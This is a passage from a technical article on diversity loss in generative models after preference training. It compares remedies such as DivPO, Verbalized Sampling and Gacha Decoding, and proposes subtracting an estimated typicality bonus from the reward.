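| D²-Align | corrects the reward, but perhaps not for typicality | tested in a trained generator |
| DivPO, DARLING and MoDA | oppose it by rewarding unusual answers | text only |
| Annotations | could shield the choice of subject from it | text only |
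| Verbalized Sampling and plain lists | leave it in place and ask for more than the default | tested on image prompts |
| Gacha Decoding and sampling from real examples | let dice or real frequencies decide instead | tested on image prompts |

The methods in the last two rows work regardless of what caused the narrowing, so their success is not evidence that raters caused it. Verbalized Sampling, for example, would also widen the outputs of a model that had narrowed because of its captions or fine-tuning examples.

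A more direct remedy than any of these would be to estimate the bonus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the equation for the typicality bias and subtract it from the reward before training. If the estimate were right, $\gamma$ would return to 1 and training would no longer favour outputs just because they are common. But the current estimate of $\alpha$ probably includes some credit for clear, well-organized writing, so subtracting it would penalize good answers along with typical ones. There is no estimate yet for images, so a developer would first need the controlled comparison of equally well-made images of robins and penguins.
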